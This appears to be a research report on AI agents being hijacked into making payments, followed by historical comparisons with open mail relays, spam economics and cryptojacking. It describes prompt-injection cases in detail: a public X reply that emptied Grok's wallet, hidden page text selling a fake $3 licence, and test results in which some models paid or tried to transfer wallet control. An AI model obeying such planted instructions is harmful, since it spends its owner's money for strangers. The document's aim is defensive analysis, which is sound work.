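Restricting API keys would not have helped, because the order arrived through a public post. Turning off orders from X replies would have helped, but someone had to change that setting, and BeInCrypto reports that the wallet had no administrator at xAI. The new block on Grok's account does not cover other chatbots that post on X and have Bankr wallets.

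CryptoSlate recommends that code outside the model check the recipient and the amount before any payment. A list of approved recipients would have blocked this transfer however the attacker worded the message, while a daily limit might only have reduced the loss. Such limits also protect against accidents. John mentions another bot, built by an OpenAI developer, that sent its entire $250,000 holding to a stranger because of a coding error.

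### Payment instructions on live web pages

Grok's attacker targeted one wallet. Other people put payment instructions on web pages and wait for an agent to read them. Several teams have searched for these pages, and the two broadest searches reported no payment instructions.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, for known injection phrases. Its Gemini model classified the matches, and then people reviewed the results. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were.

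Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from the same archive for 3,963 phrases, then checked the matches by hand. They found injections on about eight pages per million. With two other sources, they collected 15,387 injections. They sorted these by purpose, and no category involves payments.

Security companies have found payment instructions in smaller and less representative samples. Unauthorised transactions made up 6.2% of the attackers' aims in Unit 42's monitoring data. Besides the PayPal, donation and paid-plan cases, Unit 42 describes a page that pressed agents to buy $45 running shoes. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reports ten pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four trigger phrases. Two contained instructions to send money, one through PayPal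 and the other through a Stripe donation link.

Both companies' reports include the $5,000 PayPal instruction, but it comes from the same website, so they describe one case. Sewani considers it an attack intended for immediate use, because it specifies the amount and each step. But it could easily be a joke, because the PayPal account has the same name as one of the two websites Unit 42 lists, and the instruction asks for a large round sum without giving a reason.

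Searching for known phrases probably misses the better scams, because an instruction that looks like ordinary documentation can work without a phrase like "ignore your previous instructions". Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, where the attack on Grok's wallet took place.

### A fake licence for three dollars

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a more convincing scam. Somebody built a website with documentation for a fake Python library and filled it with keywords so it would rank highly in searches. An agent looking for help with a programming error might find the page and read that the error comes from a missing licence key, which costs $3.

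The demand for payment appears in text hidden from human visitors and in the page's metadata, which describes the site to search engines. The agent can pay through Stripe or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. If it pays in ether, the site displays a fake licence key. Buying the licence seems to be part of the agent's task, so the agent doesn't have to abandon that task to pay.

Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent with a browser and a payment tool that had no spending limit and used no real money. Four models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. All four are now old. Khodayari and colleagues measured lower compliance, at most 8%, but they asked models to summarise pages and used a broad mixture of injections, so their result is weak evidence of how often an agent would buy a fake licence.

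A small price makes the payment look normal, but the attacker needs many victims. Collecting $5,000 takes about 1,670 payments of $3. If 15% of agents paid, roughly the share of models that did in Zscaler's test, the site would need about 11,100 visits from agents that can spend money.

Zscaler found no confirmed victim. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, so they may have come from an earlier scam. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) nevertheless states that the campaigns caused financial losses. That summary is AI-generated and cites Zscaler, whose report doesn't support the statement. Google, Unit 42 and Sewani don't document a completed payment either. The transfer from Grok's wallet is the only confirmed loss among these cases.

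The attempts may be becoming more organised. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* noted in April that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. By July, Zscaler had linked the fake library to ten GitHub repositories, each pointing to a similar website. One of those websites was the running-shoe page Unit 42 reported in March.

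### A wallet that checks the payment itself

Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, tested whether software could stop bad payments after an agent had been fooled. Two Claude models, Opus and Haiku, each operated a cryptocurrency wallet on a test network for ten tasks, making 20 episodes. Six of the tasks contained an injection:

| Injection | Claude Opus | Claude Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice with the attacker's address | Ignored it | Ignored it |
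| Advertisement for a fake exchange | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Demand for an extra fee in a price quote | Traded without paying the fee | Declined the whole task |
| Offer of free coins that would let the attacker empty the wallet | Declined | Tried to accept, but a safety filter blocked it |
| Request to hand over ownership of the treasury | Declined | Tried to comply, but a safety filter blocked it |
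| Documentation for a fake bridge | Proposed a deposit | Proposed a deposit |

The models resisted eight of the 12 attacks. Each model did each task only once, so these results don't give a reliable success rate. Ghosh also told the models they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

A cryptocurrency bridge lets a user deposit money on one blockchain and receive the equivalent on another, so getting nothing back on the first blockchain is normal. The fake bridge exploited this. In a scripted version of the attack, a Claude model reviewing the transactions also approved every deposit.

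Ghosh's guard refused the deposits that Opus and Haiku proposed. It is ordinary code that controls the wallet's signing key, and it works in four steps:

1. It simulates the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records how the wallet's contents would change.
2. It refuses if the transaction breaks a fixed rule, such as sending money to a personal wallet that isn't on the owner's list.
3. It calculates how much value the wallet would lose and refuses if the loss is too large.
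4. It signs the transaction with conditions attached. If the real result breaks any of these conditions, the wallet cancels the whole transaction.

For step 3, let *V* be the value leaving the wallet, excluding payments to approved recipients, and let *L* be the wallet's net loss after subtracting whatever it receives in return and those approved payments. With Ghosh's settings, the guard requires

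*L* ≤ 0.03 × *V* + $25,

and total losses in a session must stay within $5,000. An exchange of $10,000 can therefore lose up to $325 to fees and price changes. A $10,000 deposit into a fake bridge loses the full $10,000, so the guard refuses it.

The guard refused the fake bridge only because it can't see money arriving on the other blockchain, so it would refuse a real bridge too. Ghosh acknowledges that owners would have to list the bridges they trust, and the protection would then depend on the quality of the list. The formula also allows small thefts. If *L* equals *V*, any loss up to about $25.77 passes, so a fake bridge could collect a $3 deposit if the session's budget had not run out.

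Step 4 is necessary because the blockchain can change between the check and the payment. In one test, an attacker who owned a currency raised its transfer fee after the guard had approved a payment, so the recipient would have received only 10% to 70% of the money. The attached conditions made the wallet cancel the payment.

Ghosh compared the guard with simpler defences in 260 scripted scenarios:

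| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented (of 140) | Legitimate scenarios completed (of 120) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed lists of permitted contracts, actions and recipients | 100 | 100 |
| Steps 1 to 3 only | 81 | 117 |
| All four steps | 131 | 117 |

All nine failures were slow drains, in which an agent made 20 to 30 exchanges that each lost about 1.8%. Every exchange passed the loss check, but the session budget kept the total loss below $4,800. An attacker could take a similar amount in the next session.

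The budget also refused nine of 200 legitimate transactions in a test across five sessions, because ordinary trading costs count towards it. Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so the 131 out of 140 isn't an estimate of how well the guard would work against real attackers.

Giving a reviewing model more information sometimes made it worse at catching attacks. In one attack, the agent used an exchange whose owner replaced the exchange's code after the check. Claude approved two of five such transactions when it saw only the transaction details. It approved all five when it also saw the simulation, which showed nothing wrong because the owner hadn't changed the code yet.

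The guard would probably have stopped the transfer from Grok's wallet at step 2, assuming the attacker's address was not on an approved list. A list of approved recipients would have done the same without simulation.

### What the payment schemes check

Payment companies have begun building schemes for agents. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the owner has authorised. If the owner is present, the merchant prepares a cart showing the items and the price, and the owner signs it. If the owner will be away, they can in advance sign a mandate that describes what the agent may buy and sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date.

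A message like Grok's would not meet this requirement, because the owner did not sign it. A signature also reveals whether anyone later altered the cart or mandate, but not whether the merchant is honest. If an owner signs a mandate for running shoes costing up to $50, the $45 pair on the page Unit 42 found fits the mandate, whether or not the seller intends to deliver the shoes.

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025 for small automatic payments, such as for one article or one use of a service. The name comes from 402, the web's long-unused code for "payment required". When an agent requests something, the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent's software signs a payment for that amount to that address and repeats the request. The server checks the payment, often through an outside service, and delivers what the agent asked for.

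The signature stops a third party from redirecting the payment or increasing it. However, the seller chooses the price and the address, and x402 doesn't check whether the purchase is sensible. If the fake software library charged its $3 through x402, an agent set to pay small charges automatically might pay without any prompt injection. The owner's wallet has to provide the spending limit and any list of approved sellers.

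In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes that replace the owner's card number with a substitute tied to a particular agent and let the owner limit what the agent may spend. A copied substitute should be much less useful to a thief than a real card number. Visa followed in October 2025 with a protocol that lets merchants verify that a visitor is an approved agent. The protocol protects merchants from malicious bots, but it doesn't protect the agent from a malicious merchant. The owner may be able to dispute a card payment afterwards, although who bears the loss is a separate legal question.

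These schemes combine a few basic controls, which stop different attacks:

| Control | What it stops | What it lets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner signs the exact cart | Orders from strangers, and changes to the price or items after signing | A fake merchant that the owner believes is real |
| Owner signs conditions in advance | Purchases outside the permitted type, price or period | A fake merchant offering the right product within the limit |
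| List of approved recipients | The transfer from Grok's wallet and the $5,000 PayPal payment | Unwanted purchases from an approved seller |
| Limit on each payment | One large theft | The $3 licence, and a series of small payments |
| Human approval of each payment | Payments the owner recognises as wrong | Payments that look reasonable |

A list of approved recipients is the strongest of these defenses against the known attacks, provided it names the final recipient. A list that only approves PayPal and Stripe would not have stopped most of the planted instructions, because they used those companies' real payment pages. The drawback is that the agent can't buy from a new seller without asking.

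Limits on each payment work best alongside a limit on the total. With a $10 limit per payment and no other control, the fake library could charge the same agent $3 a thousand times. A total budget of $50 would stop the charges after 16 payments.

Human approval works only if the owner sees enough information to recognise the fraud. A request to send $5,000 to an unknown PayPal account should be easy to refuse. But the fake library's website also targeted human developers, offering them the same $3 licence with what looked like legitimate documentation. An owner who checked the site before approving the payment might well have been fooled too.

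## What closed the open mail relays, and did that reduce spam?

Long before AI agents, spammers sent email through other people's open relays, which were mail servers that forwarded messages for anyone. A spammer could upload a message once with a long list of recipients, and the server would deliver thousands of copies. Bernstein (1996), in *Internet host SMTP server survey*, warned that in less than an hour, an attacker could tell 2,000 servers to deliver a one-megabyte message to 40,000 machines each. The attacker would upload about 2 gigabytes plus the address lists, and the servers would send 80 terabytes.

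### Why servers were open, and who paid

Open relaying was normal until the mid-1990s. Spamhaus' *The return of the open relays* (2013) explains that administrators left servers open so that users could still send mail when their own server failed. Equipment broke down more often then, and abuse was rare. In Salon's *A spam cop goes AWOL* (2001), one veteran administrator remembers getting odd looks for running a server that wasn't open.

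Around 1997, a company called Cyber Promotions began sending spam on a large scale from its own servers. When administrators blocked those servers, it switched to other companies' open relays and kept changing relays to avoid further blocks.

Spam sent through an open relay also harmed the relay's owner. It could fill the company's internet connection, leaving no room for its own email, and staff then spent hours cleaning up. *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (Lindberg, 1999) calls such relaying theft of the relay's resources and adds that it puts the owner's reputation at risk.

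Recipients and their internet providers bore most of the cost. Many people paid for the time spent downloading mail over a phone line. Lindberg calculates that a 10-kilobyte message to 10,000 customers of one provider took up 100 megabytes of disk space, so 40 such messages would fill a state-of-the-art disk. Recipients couldn't close the relay, and an owner whose server carried only a little spam had no strong reason to.

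### The share of open servers halved every year

*Allowing Relaying in SMTP* (Hoffman, 2002) gives the best measurements. Hoffman worked for the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association, and tested 500 randomly chosen mail servers on five occasions. Each time, Hoffman tried to send a message through every server and counted a server as open only if the message arrived.

Four measures might explain the results: safer settings in new mail software, the published standard RFC 2505 (Lindberg's recommendations), blocklists of open relays, and letters from government agencies, including the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The table lists them in order.

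| Date | Measure | Open servers in Hoffman's sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1998 | | 51.8% |
| May 1998 | Sendmail, the most common mail software, turns relaying off by default | |
| July 1998 | | 36.4% |
| February 1999 | RFC 2505 | |
| July 1999 | | 17.6% |
| January 2001 | | 6.4% |
| June 2001 | ORBS, a large blocklist, closes | |
| August 2002 | | 0.4% |
| 2003 | The FTC and other agencies write to 1,000 operators | |
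| January 2004 | Operation Secure Your Server: letters to tens of thousands of operators | |

Blocklists operated throughout the period, so they can't be tied to a single date. The share of open servers halved about every 12 months from January 1998 to January 2001, with no sudden drop after any one measure. The share seems to have fallen faster after January 2001, but the last figure represents only two servers.

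The new default in Sendmail probably explains much of the decline. Bernstein found that 80% of the mail servers that answered in 1996 ran Sendmail, so a change to its default could eventually reach most of them. Sendmail's *8.9.0 RELEASE NOTES* (1998) are dated May 19, too late for the change to explain much of the fall by July. After that, each relay would have closed when its administrator installed the new version, which fits a gradual decline.

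The decline in open relays is harder to credit to RFC 2505. It required mail software to be able to refuse unauthorised relaying, but Sendmail had begun refusing it by default nine months earlier. The share of open servers fell at the same pace before and after the standard appeared. The standard may still have influenced other software makers.

The FTC acted too late to have caused the fall in open relays. When the FTC (2004) announced Operation Secure Your Server with 36 other agencies, the share of servers in Hoffman's sample that were open had already been below 1% for well over a year. Some of the FTC's information was also old. Edwards (2004), who ran the abuse team at an internet provider, writes in *Operation 'Secure Your Server'* of receiving an FTC notice in May 2003 about a server that had stopped relaying a year earlier.

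Hoffman's sample may understate how common open relays were, because it came from the addresses of subscribers to the consortium's own mailing lists. But LinuxSecurity's *Open relay spam is dying out* reports a similar fall in open relays among British companies, from 91% of tested servers in 1997 to 1% in a later survey.

The number of open relays fell much less than their share of mail servers. Spamhaus puts the number at 200,000 to 250,000 in 2002, after years of growth. Redmondmag's *Open Relay Database Ceases As Spammers Evolve* (2006) reports that another blocklist, the Open Relay Database (ORDB), still listed about 225,000 when it closed in December 2006. Hoffman tested servers that handled mail for real addresses, while the blocklists looked for any open machine on a fast-growing internet. Many of the remaining relays were probably neglected machines that few people used for legitimate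 mail.

ORDB's count of open relays dropped in late 2004, some months after the FTC's letters. The campaign may have helped, although Redmondmag doesn't give a cause.

### How a blocklist made owners care

A mail server can check a blocklist and refuse messages from any address on it. The Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS) ran a well-known blocklist. A former MAPS employee points out in Spam Resource's *Ramblings about MAPS and RBL* (2001) that MAPS could not block any mail itself. Each administrator decided whether to use its list. Post calls this "a kind of group boycott" in *Of Black Holes and Decentralized Law Making in Cyberspace*.

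The boycott worked because it blocked legitimate mail as well as spam. An owner could ignore an open relay while other people bore most of the cost. Once the server was on a popular blocklist, the owner's own staff or customers found that recipients were rejecting their messages. According to Spamhaus, administrators then fixed their servers and asked the blocklists to remove them. (Spamhaus runs blocklists itself, so it isn't a neutral judge of how well they work.)

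MAPS gave administrators a chance to close a relay before listing it. ORBS, which Alan Brown ran from New Zealand, probed servers across the internet and listed open relays immediately, even if no spammer had used them. Hundreds of organisations subscribed to ORBS, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Court order gets Xtra, Actrix off spam list*.

Nobody seems to have measured how many owners closed their relays because of a blocklist. But unlike a new default, blocklists could put pressure on owners who would never have upgraded voluntarily. The two measures also supported each other, because the Sendmail version that turned relaying off by default made it easy to reject mail from servers on the MAPS list. Other blocklists replaced ORBS after it closed, so the continued fall in the share of open servers doesn't show that blocklists were unnecessary.

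### Wrong listings and lawsuits

Brown also listed servers that blocked ORBS's probes, whether or not they were open relays, and people who threatened ORBS with legal action. In May 2001, two New Zealand internet providers, Xtra and Actrix, won a court order requiring Brown to remove them from the list. Brown responded by publishing their addresses and expected large customers to block them by hand.

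Large organisations could get better treatment. Class notes from Harvard describe how ORBS blocked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) because of computers on its campus. Some companies that used ORBS then made an exception for MIT, which a small business would have been unlikely to get.

Closing relays also hurt some legitimate services. In a 2000 post to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, a company's owner wrote that the company had to give up a plan to host secure mail for other businesses. The service needed a partly open relay because there was no standard way yet for users to log in to a mail server.

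MAPS also faced lawsuits, mostly over bulk email rather than open relays. Internet News' *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS* (2000) reports that a court temporarily barred MAPS from listing the email marketer Exactis. Media3, which MAPS had listed, failed to get a similar order and later settled, according to ClickZ's *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case*.

The polling company Harris Interactive also sued AOL and Microsoft's Hotmail, which used MAPS's list. Both agreed to accept Harris Interactive's mail while MAPS still listed the company, according to Internet News' *MAPS, Harris Interactive Put Aside Differences*. A boycott depends on its largest members, which may leave when somebody sues them.

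Abandoned blocklists can also block legitimate mail. In March 2008, more than a year after ORDB had closed, its system began listing every address on the internet as an open relay. Mail servers that still used it rejected all incoming mail (Siles, 2008, *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses*).

### Spam kept growing

Spam grew as the relays closed. According to Out-Law, activists had predicted that closing them would cut spam by 90%. *One Third Of Email Spam* (Keith, 2004) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that spam was 32% of North American email in 2003, twice the share in 2001. By June 2004, the filtering company Brightmail, which measured spam differently, put it at 65% of all email.

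Hoffman concluded that the amount of spam was unrelated to the number of open relays. That goes too far. Closing the relays clearly wasn't enough to stop spam from growing, but spam might have grown even faster if they had stayed open.

Lindberg had expected this in 1999. Even if 99% of servers refused to relay, spammers would use the remaining 1% or connect directly to each recipient's server, which would cost them more. Bernstein estimated in 1996 that there were 660,000 mail servers, 1% of which would have been 6,600 machines.

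Spammers found even more plentiful substitutes for open relays. They first moved to open proxies, servers that pass on any kind of internet traffic for anyone. *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) reports that one blocklist contained 2.6 million of them on a typical day in June 2004, about ten times the number of open relays at their peak. Spammers also used viruses to take over home computers. John Levine, who has written about spam, told Redmondmag that these infected machines were sending the vast majority of spam by 2006.

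### Making senders pay with computing time

Sending spam was profitable because each extra message cost almost nothing. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring senders to do a small amount of computation for every message. The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently.

Hashcash uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without calculating it. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a varying value, and keeps changing the value until the hash begins with a required number of binary zeros, *k*. This takes about 2<sup>*k*</sup> attempts on average, but the recipient can check the answer with one calculation. Because the hashed text includes the recipient's address, a spammer has to repeat the search for each recipient.

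Laurie and Clayton asked how long the puzzle would have to take. They estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists. They then considered two kinds of spammer.

The first kind of spammer buys computers. A $500 computer that lasts 1,000 days costs 50 cents a day, and electricity and an internet connection bring the total to about $1. A spammer who runs 100 machines and wants to earn $100 a day needs another $1 from each. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per message, each machine would have to send 40,000 messages a day, so a puzzle that took just over two seconds to solve would make the business unprofitable. But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to that level if spam became scarcer. A machine could then earn $2 from 2,000 messages, so the puzzle would need to take 86,400 / 2,000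 = 43.2 seconds.

The second kind uses infected computers and pays nothing for them. Suppose spammers control a million machines and the goal is to keep spam at 1% of the 25 billion legitimate messages sent each day. Each machine must then send no more than 250 messages a day, so each puzzle must take about 346 seconds (86,400 seconds / 250 messages), or nearly six minutes.

| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer uses infected computers |
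| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per message | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Room above the average legitimate sender | About 8 times | About 4 times |
| Legitimate senders over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Legitimate senders over the limit in a busy hour | 5% | 13% |

The first column allows for spammers buying machines that solve puzzles four times as fast as ordinary ones. The last two rows come from the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The hourly figures are higher because many people turn on their computers and send several messages at once, while a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all day.

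Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every message would not work, because a puzzle hard enough to deter spammers would also hinder honest senders. But they had tested only the simplest scheme. Back replied that some designs would require a puzzle only for the first message to a new contact. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this could change the numbers but objected to the added complexity. Camp and Liu suggested easier puzzles for senders with a good reputation. CircleID reports that Dwork herself agreed that infected machines had made the original idea unusable.

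The argument applies to any charge that attackers can cover with stolen resources. A price per token discourages waste by honest customers, but it doesn't discourage a thief who has somebody else's API key.

### Limits on the sending side

Internet providers could better limit infected computers. Mail servers exchange messages through a channel called port 25, which home computers rarely need to use directly. If the provider blocks it, an infected computer has to send its spam through the provider's mail server, where the provider can count the messages and stop them.

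In Laurie and Clayton's figures, infected or otherwise exploited machines at the British provider each sent an average of 21,000 messages a day. This suggests that a limit of 250 a day would cut their output by almost 99%, and spammers would need 84 times as many machines to send the same amount. The limit would affect the same 1.56% of legitimate senders as the six-minute puzzle, but a provider knows its customers and can raise the limit for a business that asks.

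When the FTC was writing to the owners of open relays, *Operation 'Secure Your Server'* (Tillotson, 2004) asked whether the letters would go to a corner shop that couldn't fix its server or to the internet provider that could. The FTC addressed its later campaign against infected computers to the providers. Its officials suggested options that included antivirus protection and cutting off problem machines (eWeek, *FTC Urges ISPs to Crack Down on Spam Zombies*).

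Other efforts targeted the businesses spammers depended on. In November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled several large networks of infected computers. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, then recovered over the following months as spammers moved to other hosts.

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) looked for a part of the spam business that would be harder to replace. The researchers bought products advertised in spam, traced the payments, and found that three banks handled them for about 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer can replace an infected computer in minutes, but finding a new bank takes much longer. Pressure on payment providers might also work against people who resell stolen AI access and accept PayPal, though less well against those who take cryptocurrency.

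### The agent as an open relay

An agent that accepts instructions from anyone who can message it resembles an open relay, as does a public chatbot that answers any question. A safer default would follow the rule in RFC 2505, which is to accept mail for the server's own users or from authorised machines and refuse everything else. RFC 2505 also warns against relying on the name a sender gives, because it is easy to forge. An agent has the same reason to ignore a message that has only the owner's name as proof of who sent it.

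The rule fails if another program hides where a message came from. Open relays made a partial return in 2012 and 2013, and Spamhaus blamed most of them on badly configured firewalls and security devices. These passed outside mail to the company's server under an internal address, so the server treated spam as if it came from inside the company. The same failure occurs in an agent when its software presents a stranger's message as the user's.

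Closing relays to strangers also led spammers to infect the computers of people who were allowed to send mail. Attackers could respond to better-protected agents similarly, by turning to indirect prompt injection. A login would not stop this, just as it would not stop spam from an infected customer's computer.

The biggest difference between open relays and hijacked agents is who suffers the loss. An open relay mostly harmed other people, so many owners acted only after a boycott. When a stranger uses an agent's tokens, the owner pays the bill and already has a reason to stop it, provided they notice. Blocking the agent's traffic would add little to that incentive. Blocking could matter more when outsiders use a hijacked agent to send spam or attack other systems, because the owner may lose only a few dollars in tokens while the victims lose much more.

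## What ended cryptocurrency mining in browsers but not in the cloud?

Mining cryptocurrency turns stolen processor time directly into money, so the thief doesn't need something to advertise, as spammers do, or customers, as resellers of AI access do. Miners' computers race to solve a puzzle like the ones in Hashcash. The first to succeed adds the next batch of transactions to the blockchain and receives new coins. Most miners join a pool, which combines their computers and divides the coins according to how much work each computer did, so even a slow computer earns a little.

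A miner's expected income per day is

(*h* / *H*) × *R* × *P*,

where *h* is the speed of the miner's computers, *H* is the speed of all miners combined, *R* is the number of new coins per day and *P* is the price of a coin. An honest miner has to subtract the cost of equipment and electricity, which may leave a loss. Trend Micro's *Navigating the Landscape of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Mining* explains that criminals can profit even from ordinary processors, which mine less efficiently than graphics processors, because somebody else pays those costs.

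Cryptojacking is mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers without their permission. Attackers have done it in web browsers, in cloud accounts and on free services for building software. It nearly disappeared from browsers but continues in the cloud.

### Coinhive's script

Coinhive first appeared in September 2017 on a German image board, according to *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018). It supplied a script that website owners could add to their pages. The script mined the cryptocurrency Monero in a visitor's browser while the page was open, and Coinhive kept 30% of the proceeds. Some website owners saw this as an alternative to advertising. Many didn't tell their visitors, and attackers added the script to websites they had broken into.

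*A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018) counted 30,611 websites with Coinhive's script in December 2017. But few people visited such sites. *A Retrospective Analysis of User Exposure to (Illicit) Cryptocurrency Mining* (Holz, Perino and colleagues, 2020) studied traffic from North American research and education networks with more than 100,000 users. A web scan in March 2018 had found 41,359 suspected mining sites. Over 30 days, these users connected to only 441 of them, and those visits made up 4,202 of 8 billion connections.

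Visitors didn't stay long either. Among users of the researchers' browser extension, the median visit to a mining site lasted about 30 seconds, and only 10% of visits lasted more than 16 minutes.

### The decline began before Coinhive closed

Holz and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites three times in 2018. They also checked samples of the results by hand, which makes it possible to remove the expected false alarms:

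| Date | Suspected mining sites | Share confirmed in the sample | Estimated real mining sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2018 | 1,239 | 96% | 1,190 |
| March 2018 | 994 | 95% | 940 |
| July 2018 | 742 | 78% | 580 |

The number halved in six months, even though the July scan looked for many more kinds of mining script. Traffic to Coinhive also fell, from peaks of 22,000 connections a day on the research networks to a few thousand at most in the second half of the year.

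Less popular websites may have been slower to change. The same calculation gives a rate of 0.015% for the 265 million domains scanned in March and 0.018% for a sample of about 20 million in the summer, although the later scan was better at finding miners. *Inadvertently Making Cyber Criminals Rich* (Bijmans, Booij and Doerr, 2019) found mining on 0.011% of 49 million domains around the end of 2018.

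Coinhive closed in March 2019. *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?* (Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues, 2020) reports that about eight months later, only 24 of 2,770 websites that had mined before the closure were still mining. This drop overstates the closure's effect, because mining sites often stop within weeks anyway. The 24 sites used eight scripts, and a search for those scripts found 632 websites, about 2% of the number that had carried Coinhive's script at the end of 2017. That count leaves out any sites using other scripts.

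Later evidence comes from studies of WebAssembly, a format that lets web pages run heavy calculations quickly. Most browser miners relied on it. *WebAssembly and Security* (2024) cites a 2019 finding that half of the websites using WebAssembly used it for mining or to hide code. *An Empirical Study of Real-World WebAssembly Binaries* (2021) reports that by 2021, miners made up less than 1% of the WebAssembly files found on the web. Part of this drop reflects the growth of other uses.

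*The Promise and Pitfalls of WebAssembly* (He, Cao and colleagues, 2025) offers a better test of whether mining came back. The researchers collected files from live websites up to October 2023 and scanned 4,427 of them with VirusTotal. It flagged eight as miners, all of which websites had deployed by June 2018. The true number could be higher, since VirusTotal missed every processor-seizing tool in the sample that Hu and colleagues submitted.

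### Which cause mattered most?

Coinhive gave financial reasons for closing. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Coinhive Monero Miner Set to Close*, it cited a fall of more than 85% in Monero's price within a year and a drop of more than 50% in mining speed after Monero changed its rules. Another rule change was due the day after the closure. If nothing else affecting Coinhive's income had changed, the falls in price and mining speed would have cut it to about 7.5% of its earlier level (0.15 × 0.5).

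Website owners had the same problem. Varlioglu and colleagues cite an estimate that mining earned more than advertising only if a visitor stayed longer than about 5.5 minutes. If advertising income stayed the same, an 85% fall in the coin's price would raise that minimum to about 37 minutes, and very few visits lasted that long.

Attackers who had added the script to other people's websites gave up no advertising income, so low prices should have discouraged them less. But security researcher Troy Mursch told Krebs on Security (2019) that most of these attackers had already left Coinhive for mining pools with much lower fees.

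Filters probably helped too. Browser extensions and company networks blocked known mining addresses, which was easy because Coinhive dominated the market. More than 85% of the mining connections that Holz and colleagues recorded on the research networks went to Coinhive, so blocking a handful of addresses would have stopped most of them. Some websites tried to evade the filters. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* found 836 sites that loaded the script from Coinhive's usual address and 940 that loaded it from elsewhere but still used Coinhive's servers. Also blocking those servers would have stopped both groups.

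Holz and colleagues credit the decline in 2018 to better filters, lower prices and repairs to Drupal, a system for running websites that attackers had exploited to plant miners. They don't separate the three effects. Falling income is the best-supported explanation for the start of the decline, because it also explains why the main supplier gave up. But price can't be the whole story. Monero rose above its March 2018 price again in 2021, and He and colleagues found no new wave of browser miners. (Monero had changed its mining method by then, so this isn't a clean test.)

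Coinhive's closure stopped many of the remaining miners. Six months later, in September 2019, more than 7,000 websites still carried its script, which no longer worked, and nobody had replaced it with another. Many of these scripts would presumably have continued mining if Coinhive had survived.

### Why the cloud was different

Browser mining stops when the visitor closes the page, but software installed on the machine can keep running. Holz and colleagues found that all 56 phones of one cheap model on a European mobile network had contacted mining sites, and they suspect the cause was apps that installed themselves without the users' consent.

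A cloud account is much more valuable to an intruder than a phone, because an intruder with the right permissions can start many powerful machines and run them day and night. The intruder installs ordinary mining software and joins a public pool, without needing a website, visitors or a specialised supplier like Coinhive. Closing one pool would have left intruders plenty of others. In 2023, Microsoft listed the ten mining addresses that intruders in its customers' accounts had recently used most.

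Low cryptocurrency prices also matter less to a thief who doesn't pay for the machines. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) estimates that a criminal group called TeamTNT mined about $8,100 worth of cryptocurrency on stolen cloud machines, which cost the victims more than $430,000. This is the source of the often-repeated figure of $53 in damage for every dollar mined. The estimate covers only one group, and the ratio depends on the coin, its price and the kind of machine, but it shows that mining can be very inefficient and still make money for the thief.

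Mining is easy to recognise, but an intruder can start it quickly. Rosenblatt, an editor at Google Cloud, wrote that in some cases in 2021 attackers downloaded mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in. An owner who waits for the monthly bill, or for a person to read an alert, may lose a lot of money before responding.

### How much cloud crime is mining?

Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021) found that attackers used 43 of 50 compromised cloud machines (86%) for mining. Even if Google had chosen the machines at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about 74% to 93%. The sample may also overrepresent mining, because a machine running at full power attracts more attention than one copying files.

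Later figures are lower, but they don't measure the same thing:

- For the first half of 2024, Enzoic's *Google Threat Horizon Analysis* reports that about 60% of intruders' actions in Google's data were mining, and 24% were attempts to move from the first machine to others.
- In the next set of Google figures, 62.2% of intruders' activity was attempts to move to other machines. Chuvakin, in *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #11 Is Out!*, was "not sure what happened to cryptomining" and joked that it might be fixed. Such an abrupt change more likely came from a different way of counting.
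- For the second half of 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) analyses the cloud incidents that Mandiant handled. Data theft was the aim in 73%. Mining has no category of its own, and the two categories that could contain it ("resources co-opting" and "other") add up to 9%.

Mandiant's customers are probably not typical victims, since a company that finds a miner may just delete the machine and dispute the bill instead of hiring Mandiant. The same report shows that mining continues. In December 2025, attackers installed miners within about 48 hours of the announcement of React2Shell, a serious flaw in software for building websites.

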